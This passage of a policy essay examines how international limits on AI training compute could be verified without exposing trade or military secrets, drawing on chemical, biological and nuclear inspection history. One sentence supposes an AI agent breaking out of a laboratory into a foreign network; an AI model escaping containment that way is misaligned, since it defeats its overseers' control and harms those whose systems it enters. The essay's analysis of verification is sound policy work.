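It is hard to say how many sales Nvidia has lost to such suspicion. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but US export controls alone could explain much of that. Customers elsewhere may worry more about delay than about spying. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, called the new American requirements "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks.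 He said his company would readily adopt the tracking software if it helped those customers get their chips approved.

Companies tend to mix together objections about trade secrets, chip security and lost sales. Lost sales are a real cost, but they don't make information secret or a chip insecure, so lawmakers can ask different questions about each objection. They can test a concern about secrets like any other trade secret claim. For a security objection, they need to know whether the check accepts commands, who holds the keys and whether outside experts have tested it. For lost sales, they need evidence of which customers would leave and what those customers could buy instead.

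The remedies differ as well. Confidential reporting protects secrets but doesn't fix a security flaw in a chip. Thorough testing might fix the flaw but still leave foreign buyers suspicious of the American government. Applying the rule to every American chip maker would stop customers from switching from one to another, but not to a Chinese one.

### How much detail a verifier needs

Regulators can make most hardware disclosures less revealing by asking for a range, a total or a yes-or-no answer. The table shows how coarse the answers can be before they stop helping a verifier.

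| Detail | Less revealing version | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | A range | When the range covers both legal and illegal amounts of compute |
| Type of chip | A speed class | When chips in the same class differ greatly in speed |
| Location | The country | When an inspector has to visit the site |
| Network layout | Whether links exceed a set speed | When developers can train a large model over slower links |
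| Power use | A monthly total for each site | When the margin of error could hide a prohibited run |
| Utilisation | None, with the verifier assuming full speed | When full speed would put a legal run over the limit |
| Logs | A list of jobs, with the chips and hours each one used | When the verifier has to know what a job did |

Utilisation is the easiest detail to leave out. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer has 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running at full speed for 90 days, the chips could perform only 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the verifier doesn't need to know how efficiently the developer used them. The verifier does have to use the top speed for the fastest number format the chips support, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. With 20,000 chips, the full-speed total would exceed the limit, and the developer might prefer to reveal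 its utilisation to show that it had complied.

Ranges work in a similar way. At 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days, a range of 10,000 to 20,000 chips gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all of which is below the limit. A range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips goes up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the limit, so it doesn't show whether the actual total is over or under.

Looking for undeclared runs takes more precision. If a verifier knows a site's total compute only to within a certain percentage, the developer could hide that percentage of it. The largest acceptable error is therefore

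largest error = compute limit ÷ total compute at the site

A site with 100,000 such chips at 40 per cent utilisation performs 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 32 per cent of that total, so a smaller error could not hide it. Over a year the same site performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest acceptable error falls to about 8 per cent. The biggest companies therefore have to provide the most exact figures, although they have the most to lose from disclosing them. A verifier can accept larger percentage errors by checking more often, because each check then covers less compute, but each extra report reveals more about the developer's schedule.

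Network layout can usually stay secret if the rule concerns only whether chips can train a model together. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of links between small groups of chips, for example 128 per group. The links would be fast enough for the chips to answer users' questions but too slow to join a large training run. An inspector would have to check each group's outside connections, but not the wiring within it. The speed limit becomes less reliable as developers get better at training models over slow links, and Scher and Thiergart warn that verifiers may eventually have to monitor fairly small data centres.

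For power use, the length of time between readings matters as much as their accuracy. An hourly average would cover 360 steps in the earlier example, so it would hide the length of each step and therefore the number of tokens per step. It would still show roughly how heavily the site was being used. A monthly total hides almost everything about the training method, but it can still be compared with a declared number of chip-hours if the verifier knows roughly how much power the chips use for different kinds of work.

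Delaying publication would protect a developer's plans as well as its methods, since a rival gains little from learning how the developer divided its chips two years ago. But the regulator needs location reports promptly, because if it learned a year late that chips had left Malaysia, the company that bought them would probably no longer exist.

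## Allowing for classified programmes and rival states

A company may want to announce how many chips it has, because a large number impresses investors and recruits. If a defence ministry rents some of those chips, a security agency may want the same number kept secret. The agency is worried about hostile states, so it may object even to disclosures that no competitor could use.

Security agencies have said little in public about AI verification, so most of the concerns described here are inferred from how governments use AI and from what they said in earlier arms negotiations.

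Disclosure could reveal what the armed forces use a model for. A list of practice tasks might show that a developer had trained its model to plan air strikes, or to transcribe a particular dialect. Disclosure could also reveal intelligence sources. If the disclosed training data included a foreign ministry's private messages, the ministry would learn that someone was intercepting them. US law requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods, so American agencies would almost certainly raise this objection.

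A count of a country's chips shows a rival how strong or weak the country is. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can add computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Governments have admitted to similar worries about other weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 British Admiralty memorandum warning that inspectors might discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen.

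An attacker would want to know which buildings are used for military work and how they get their power. Governments also use many of the same chips as companies. An inspector who examined a chip closely enough to rule out a backdoor might find a flaw that could also be exploited in military computers.

### When no agreement is possible

Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms when both could save money by doing so. A state could prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating is not a sufficient answer. But inspectors with that much access might also learn how to attack the state.

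Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

In their model, one state might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, monitoring can deter cheating when

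[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitor detects cheating in a given period, λ is the chance that the cheating succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of trying. G is how much more the cheating state gets if it succeeds than if it is caught. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding conflict or an arms race, so it is the most the cheating state can lose. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either through monitoring or because it succeeds and becomes obvious.

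Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 4, G is 20 and k is 0.5, in arbitrary units. The monitor then needs at least a 31 per cent chance of detection in each period. If G doubles to 40, that minimum rises to 86 per cent. A state that thinks a secret AI breakthrough would give its rival a decisive lead will therefore demand much more intrusive monitoring than one that thinks the lead would be brief.

The upper limit depends on how quickly the monitor's military prospects improve as it sees more. The two states can choose from a range of arrangements if those prospects improve slowly, but there may be no workable arrangement if they improve quickly.

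Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office in charge of his personal security. US officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. But Saddam had good reason to fear inspectors, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is cheating.

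Security agencies, like companies, can exaggerate the risks of disclosure. Coe and Vaynman report that in the 1980s Soviet political leaders decided their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The Soviet Union then accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Coe and Vaynman chose to study Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases are good evidence that the trade-off can block an agreement, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

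### A data centre with civilian and military users

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP without safety-testing it first. In one of them, a company and the armed forces share a data centre. The table shows what the other state might see there. The chances of detection are invented.

| What the rival sees | Chance of detecting a banned run in each period | What it learns about military work |
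|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10% | Little beyond the size of the site |
| Number of chips and monthly energy use | 40% | How much capacity the armed forces could call on |
| A list of jobs, with the chips and hours each one used | 80% | How much computing the armed forces use, and when they need more |
| The code and data behind every job | 95% | What the military models do and what intelligence they learned from |

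Suppose the government that owns the site will share the job list but nothing more revealing. An agreement is possible if the rival needs a 31 per cent chance of detection, since chip numbers and energy use would be enough. If the rival needs 86 per cent, there can be no agreement, because inspectors would have to see the code and data. Without the military users, the government might let inspectors see much more, and trade secrets would be the main obstacle.

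Even a modest disclosure can become more revealing over time. Daley points out that a series of summary figures could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the figures and analyse them later with better AI. A cautious government will therefore share less. The rival will then be less certain that the government is complying and will ask for more access, which will make the government more worried about spying.

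In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and explain why some are harder to control than others. They consider distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who check one use of a widely used technology will probably learn about others.

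| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Examples | Prospects for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Good |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Production of nuclear fuel | Moderate, with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, military aircraft | Moderate, with few inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 | Very poor |

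Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A ban would have required close inspection, because almost any satellite that can approach another could also damage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as hard to control as cyber weapons, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. But their data excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, so their forecast for AI is an extrapolation. Daley is a little more hopeful about large training clusters, which are industrial sites that need a lot of power, cooling and networking.

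A limit on training compute also avoids part of the problem if it applies to military and civilian models alike, because a verifier can then identify large training runs without having to know which are military. Inspectors could still discover other secrets, because the same machines do military and civilian work. Exempting military models would make the problem worse, since the verifier would then have to establish which runs were military.

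### What current laws exempt

Existing AI laws nevertheless exempt a good deal of military work.

| Rule | Treatment of national security | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | No summary for systems developed for national security or defence that only a federal entity can use | The public learns nothing about those systems, and a model with both kinds of customer gets no protection for sensitive details |
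| EU AI Act | Does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | A regulator may have to take the developer's word that a system has no other use |
| California's SB 53 | Developers may redact published safety documents to protect national security | The developer decides what to remove |
| Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Excludes national defence and lets governments exclude activities that protect national security | Countries can join and still keep all their military AI outside the treaty |

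A developer can sell a special version of a public model to the government. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. If only federal bodies can use such a version, AB 2013 might not require a summary of its training data, even though the public version needs one. A reader of the public summary then can't tell what the developer added for the government.

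The EU exemption covers private contractors as well as governments. It refers to AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a model that a developer supplies only to a defence ministry. A system sold to both an army and a hospital falls under the AI Act.

SB 53 is more demanding, because a developer that removes a passage must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the reason was genuine. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer arguably doesn't have to assess the dangers of a lawful military use.

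Most of these exemptions depend on what a model is for, which a verifier can't determine by inspecting a chip. If a regulator finds an undeclared training run, the company may say it was for a defence customer, and a regulator without security clearance can't check. Rival states would have even more trouble checking each other's claims, since either could call any run military.

A drafter could instead keep military models under the rule and restrict who checks them. Article 78 of the EU AI Act already does this for certain high-risk civilian systems developed by police or immigration authorities. Those authorities may keep the technical documents on their own premises, and only regulators' staff with the right clearance may read them. A government could use the same arrangement to check its own armed forces. It wouldn't work between rival states, because neither would give clearance to the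 other's inspectors.

### Keeping military work out of inspectors' sight

If cleared inspectors are not an option, states can try to keep their military computing away from the sites that inspectors visit. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. Inspectors could then examine a company's data centre without learning anything about the armed forces.

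Separating military from civilian computing is expensive where they already share machines. The US Defense Department, for instance, buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A closed military site would also be the obvious place to hide a prohibited run.

One answer is to limit how many chips a closed site may have. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can perform at most about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a site would need about 3,200 of them to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. The limit would therefore have to cover all of a country's uninspected chips combined, and the country's armed forces would probably want more than 3,200. The verifier would also have to count chips it isn't allowed to see, for example by tracking every chip from the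 factory.

A high compute threshold would leave much military work outside the agreement without anyone having to identify it. Adapting a model with 500 billion weights to 10 billion tokens of military data takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The armed forces could therefore adapt a civilian model without declaring the work.

A high threshold doesn't help an agency that wants to secretly train its own frontier model. The verifier also has to make sure that many small jobs aren't pieces of a large one. As Daley notes, developers can give a model new abilities without another training run by letting it use more computing power when it answers.

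States could also leave out AI in weapons and mobile devices. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, but five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They rate the prospects for verification of AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after the same effort, partly because governments are protective of their weapons.

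An agreement that excluded weapons could still cover the data centres where developers train large models. It wouldn't control what the armed forces did with a model afterwards, including whether they let it choose targets.

Harack and colleagues assume that spies and soldiers will use AI for secret work, but they are still much more optimistic about verification in data centres than Vaynman and Volpe are about verifying AI in general. They rely on computer systems that could check compliance with a rule without revealing either state's secrets to the other. Vaynman and Volpe expect that verification would require access to the workings of AI systems, and that governments would refuse it. The disagreement therefore depends more on whether engineers can build systems that withstand a hostile state than on the history of arms control.

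If they can't, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how states use AI rather than on what AI they have. A state can see some effects of a rival's actions without inspecting the rival's computers, but it can respond only after the damage is done.

### What the United States and China have said

So far, the United States and China have dealt mostly with conduct and incidents when discussing AI. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

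Published accounts of the dialogue mention no inspections, declarations or other ways for either country to check on the other. The closest is a November remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each country could apply these practices to its own models without showing the other the results.

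Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

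This pledge covers the kind of AI that Harack and colleagues think is hardest to verify. A rival would probably need access to the system that controls the weapon to confirm that a person had approved a strike.

In September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union called for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI standards, but neither the United States nor China signed the call (The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*). In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

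Any claim that security agencies have kept verification off the agenda would be a guess. On the American side, Trump's dislike of global rules is enough to explain its absence. Competition may matter too. Daley argues that a country which expects a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has little reason to warn its rival of what it is doing.

Even the incident channel will require some disclosure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information. If the United States warned China that an AI agent had broken out of a laboratory and into a Chinese network, it would also reveal something about what its models can do.

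## Learning from chemical, biological and nuclear inspections

When governments proposed to inspect chemical manufacturers, drug companies and nuclear plant operators, these industries argued, as AI developers do now, that inspectors would expose their secrets. Their governments also had military secrets to protect. The talks on chemical weapons produced a treaty with inspections, but the talks on biological weapons collapsed.

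### How the chemical industry came to accept inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from an international body in The Hague visit commercial plants because many of the ingredients for these weapons also have civilian uses. A manufacturer can turn thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, into mustard agent in one step.

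The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by a research agency of the US Congress, recounts that part of the American chemical industry successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War later led the large companies to avoid military work. In 1978 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began to support a chemical weapons ban because its members no longer had any weapons business to lose, wanted to help write the inspection rules, and expected opposition to damage their image.

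In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to make more plants subject to inspection. The draft covered plants that made certain dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The industry proposed that any plant capable of making chemical weapons could be inspected at random, so that foreign competitors would share the burden. In return, it wanted procedures that protected trade secrets.

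The US government first favoured this proposal, then helped to narrow it because it would have opened sensitive military sites to routine inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that American negotiators often spoke of protecting industry's secrets, but military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem in the talks. When a government says it is resisting inspections on behalf of its companies, it is worth asking the companies whether they share its objections.

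AI companies have less reason to cooperate than chemical companies did. Chemical companies gave up nothing they wanted to sell when they agreed not to make nerve gas, whereas a limit on training compute would restrict an AI developer's main product. A rule that only requires safety tests would burden developers less, so they might support it for the same reasons the chemical companies had.

### What the trial inspections found

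Governments and companies rehearsed the inspections before agreeing to them. In the third American trial, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, one member of the inspection team was a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and had orders to spy on it. He looked around, read records, and worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because he spent two and a half days doing nothing but spying and his hosts watched him less closely than they watched the other inspectors.

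The trial shows that an expert can learn valuable secrets on a short visit, but it doesn't show that a competitor would choose to get them this way. A spy would first have to get onto the team visiting the right plant. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that bribing or hiring an employee would almost certainly be easier, and concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the existing threat. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal their information, and current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the incidents. With only 11 replies, the survey is weak evidence of how common such theft was.

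Companies also used the trials to find ways to limit exposure. At the second American trial, the host installed a locked container for documents that inspectors would need on later visits, so no confidential drawings had to leave the site.

Britain held trial inspections at government sites, where the main concern was protecting military and intelligence secrets. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records the lessons that a British official drew from them. The first was that inspectors can be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Another was that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led.

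The rehearsals seem to have reassured the industry. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, the head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association told the Senate that his members had at first shared many of the critics' concerns, but had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again".

An AI developer could repeat the Monsanto test by giving a rival's former engineer exactly the access a rule would allow and seeing what he could reconstruct. Daley similarly proposes that a technical body measure how much each technical monitoring method reveals, including when an adversary combines many answers with other data.

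### How managed access works

Routine inspections under the convention cover industrial plants that governments have declared. In a challenge inspection, one member state accuses another of a violation and inspectors visit the suspected site, declared or not. Because the site may be a military base or a weapons laboratory, the inspected government can use managed access, in which it negotiates what inspectors see in each place and protects unrelated secrets. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the treaty's rules for the process.

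1. The accusing state names the site and explains its concern. The inspected government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. Citizens of the two states can't serve on the team, though the accusing state may name an observer.

2. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of the site, they negotiate. The inspected government may propose a different boundary, but it has to include the whole area requested. Meanwhile, inspectors record the vehicles that leave.

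3. Staff at the site describe its layout and may point out equipment, documents or areas that they consider sensitive and irrelevant. The inspectors then write a plan.

4. The government has to let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Staff may first remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers. In exceptional cases, they may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

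5. Staff may restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the substances they break down into, are present. A company can then show that a tank holds no nerve agent without revealing what it does hold.

6. Under random selective access, the inspectors see only a certain number or percentage of the buildings, but they choose which ones. The same method can be used on the rooms and contents of a sensitive building.

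7. If the government refuses full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The government may not hide a violation by invoking its right to protect secrets.

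Random selection is more likely to catch a violation that is spread across more buildings. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and inspectors may enter ten. If the host is making weapons in one building, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If it is using four, they have a 70 per cent chance of choosing at least one. The host can't prepare only the buildings where no weapons are made, because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will pick.

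The last step matters most for drafting a disclosure rule, because a company that may only say yes or no to an inspector will often say no, leaving the regulator to accept the refusal or go to court. Under the convention, the host can protect almost anything but must still address the suspicion. Because the duty is only to make a reasonable effort, however, a determined state could keep offering inadequate alternatives until the inspectors' 84 hours ran out.

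When Tucker was writing, no one had tested managed access in a real challenge inspection. No state requested one in the convention's first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Tucker lists fear of a retaliatory inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources among the considerations that would affect such a request. Secrecy can therefore discourage states from requesting inspections as well as from accepting them. The rehearsals are good evidence that managed access can protect a cooperative host, but weak evidence that it would detect cheating.

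### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add one. The draft called for annual declarations by relevant sites, investigations of suspected violations, and visits to declared sites even when no one had alleged a violation.

American drug companies objected mainly to "clarification visits", in which inspectors would follow up questions about a declaration. Their trade association, PhRMA, opposed these visits. It supported declarations and investigations of suspected violations, though it disagreed with advocates of the protocol about the details. A letter quoted by Brown (2021), an official at the US Commerce Department, shows that the heads of PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization regarded clarification visits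 as "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would put companies' research at risk.

The companies also feared for their reputations. Lisa Seachrist, in the trade publication BioWorld, quoted a PhRMA official who warned that a bad protocol could link a company's name to biological weapons. An industry source complained to her about proposals to declare the exact number of fermenters at a site, since nobody could guarantee that number on any given day. Declaring a range would have resolved that complaint, but not the fear of an expert looking around the site.

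Both trade associations had supported the chemical treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so they were not against all inspections. One reason for the difference may be that biological secrets are easier to copy. A thief can grow more of a production strain from a few stolen cells, but cannot do the same with a chemical sample.

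On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) lists risks to American preparations against biological attack, to commercial information and to international coordination of export controls. The talks ended on 18 August without even an agreed final report (Rissanen, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, 2001).

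Concerns about commercial secrecy contributed to the protocol's failure, but they were probably not the main cause. The companies' strongest objections concerned one part of the draft, which negotiators could have changed or removed. Yet Mahley said that the United States would be "unable to support the current text, even with changes", according to the Arms Control Association, and he refused to endorse further negotiations. If the American government had been worried mainly about trade secrets, it would have had more reason to keep negotiating.

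The government also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see how easily terrorists could do the same. Inspectors might have mistaken such work for a violation, or learned from it where American defences were weak.

The risk that inspections would miss cheating was a serious objection by itself, because a weapons programme can fit into a small laboratory. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that cheats would use the confidentiality rules to conceal violations, while honest companies' secrets would leak. The same objection applies to any managed access arrangement, unless the host must settle the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

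Other governments also contributed to the failure. Some wanted looser export controls in return for agreeing, and might have blocked the protocol even if the United States had accepted it. Daley also attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, which he describes as ordinary politics.

After the talks collapsed, the Washington think tank CSIS invited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan their own trial inspections. Their detailed plans came too late to influence a treaty, but they suggest that at least some people in the industry thought workable inspections were possible.

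### How nuclear inspectors protect commercial secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its founding statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. Only people assigned to inspect a particular site may see its confidential data, and the agency's head can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

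Western European countries and Japan worried a great deal about their trade secrets when the agency was founded. By 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, no member country or plant operator had complained that inspectors had compromised trade secrets. That is a good record, but it doesn't prove that nothing leaked, since a company may never find out how a competitor learned something.

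IAEA inspectors had also asked for relatively little, visiting only declared sites until the early 1990s and relying mainly on records and measurements of a few materials. This approach protected operators well but missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access but let governments use managed access to protect commercial secrets.

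Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, posed a harder problem because a centrifuge's design is a trade secret and would also help anyone building a bomb. In 1983 the main countries that used the technology agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. The inspectors could check that the pipework and the uranium matched the operator's declaration without seeing inside the machines.

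### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear warheads are even more sensitive. If two countries agreed to dismantle some, each would want proof that the other was handing over real warheads, but neither would let a foreign inspector measure one. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for an inspector to confirm that two objects are the same without learning what either looks like inside. Their method adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

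The owner provides a genuine warhead as a reference, along with the one to be dismantled. A machine fires neutrons through each object at a set of detectors on the far side. Denser parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly exposes the detectors beforehand, giving them starting counts chosen so that a genuine warhead should bring them all to the same total. The table uses invented numbers.

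| | Detector behind a dense part | Detector behind a light part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting count, known only to the owner | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Count added by a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total the inspector sees | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Count added by a fake | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Total the inspector sees for the fake | 5,500 | 5,000 |

Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, or about 71 here, so a difference of 500 is far too large to be due to chance. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees only a flat pattern with the expected random variation.

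A dishonest owner might prepare one set of detectors to suit the reference and another to suit a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set goes with which object. A cheating owner has at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each round, and about a 3 per cent chance of passing five independent rounds. An owner who cheats also loses the protection, because the uneven totals reveal something about how the two objects differ.

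Glaser and his co-authors had tested the idea only in computer simulations. In 2016 he and Goldston, with Sébastien Philippe and Francesco d'Errico, published an experiment that used arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics that either side could tamper with. The bubble counts showed whether two arrangements matched without revealing how the cubes were arranged. The experiment is good evidence that the physics works on simple objects, but it did not include a real warhead or an opponent trying to cheat.

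A match also shows only that the two objects are alike, so if the reference is a fake, an identical fake will pass. The inspector therefore needs some reason to trust the reference, such as having chosen it at random from missiles on active duty. High-energy neutrons do little to distinguish between isotopes of uranium, so a dummy with the right shape but the wrong mix of uranium isotopes might pass unless the inspector added another kind of measurement.

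A similar comparison could show that a company is running the same AI model it submitted for testing, and cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs for this. But a match can't show how much compute went into training the model, or that the company has no other models.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

People who think AI inspections are practical usually point to the hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would use challenge inspections, among other methods, to find undeclared chips. They think it could work because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them for a frontier model. Daley considers large AI clusters harder to detect than missile silos, which satellites can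 count, but easier to detect than biological laboratories used for weapons, which look like any other laboratory.

The comparison with silos weakens as the rules get stricter. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. That many chips fit into a single cabinet, so finding them would be more like looking for a small laboratory than a silo. They would also rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales. They admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

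Chemical inspections are a less useful precedent once inspectors are inside, because the managed access rules are designed for evidence and secrets that are both physical objects.

| Measure | At a chemical plant | At a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the exits | Inspectors record and check vehicles | A model can leave through a cable or in someone's pocket |
| Covering equipment | Hides details that inspectors don't need | Hides the hardware but not what it computes |
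| Logging off computers | Protects unrelated records | May stop the very activity that inspectors came to check |
| Limiting samples | Reveals only whether listed chemicals are present | Requires software that turns code and data into a yes or no |
| Selecting at random | Inspectors choose the buildings | Inspectors choose the servers and the times |

A 400-gigabit link can transmit a model with 500 billion weights in about 20 seconds. A developer could therefore delete or move the evidence long before the Chemical Weapons Convention's 108-hour deadline for access. An inspector with a connection to the same machine could steal the model just as quickly. The risk of theft is closer to that in biological inspections than in chemical ones, because a copied model, like a stolen strain, is as good as the original.

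Random selection might transfer best to AI. A run that takes up 32 per cent of a site's computing has about a 98 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of ten checks of randomly chosen servers at randomly chosen times. But inspectors would have to be able to tell what a server is doing, and a developer that could pause the run when they arrived would escape detection. The checks would therefore have to use records that the developer can't alter afterwards.

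Another lesson Baker and colleagues take from nuclear inspections is that inspectors can presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate. This presumption would discourage stalling, but it could also punish a state that is protecting other secrets, as Iraq was in the 1990s. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could make refusal a procedural violation. Drafters could then set a penalty for refusal without treating it as proof of a secret training run.

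Daley doubts the comparison more fundamentally. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could prevent the other from destroying it, and a race for a lasting lead in AI may offer no such basis for restraint.

He also warns against expecting engineers to settle how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

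Scientists from several countries later spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting such explosions, and negotiators used their work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley cites this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. He thinks similar work on AI verification would have to move much faster, and suggests starting with short national or unofficial exercises before governments settle on their negotiating positions.

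## Choosing who sees what, and on what terms

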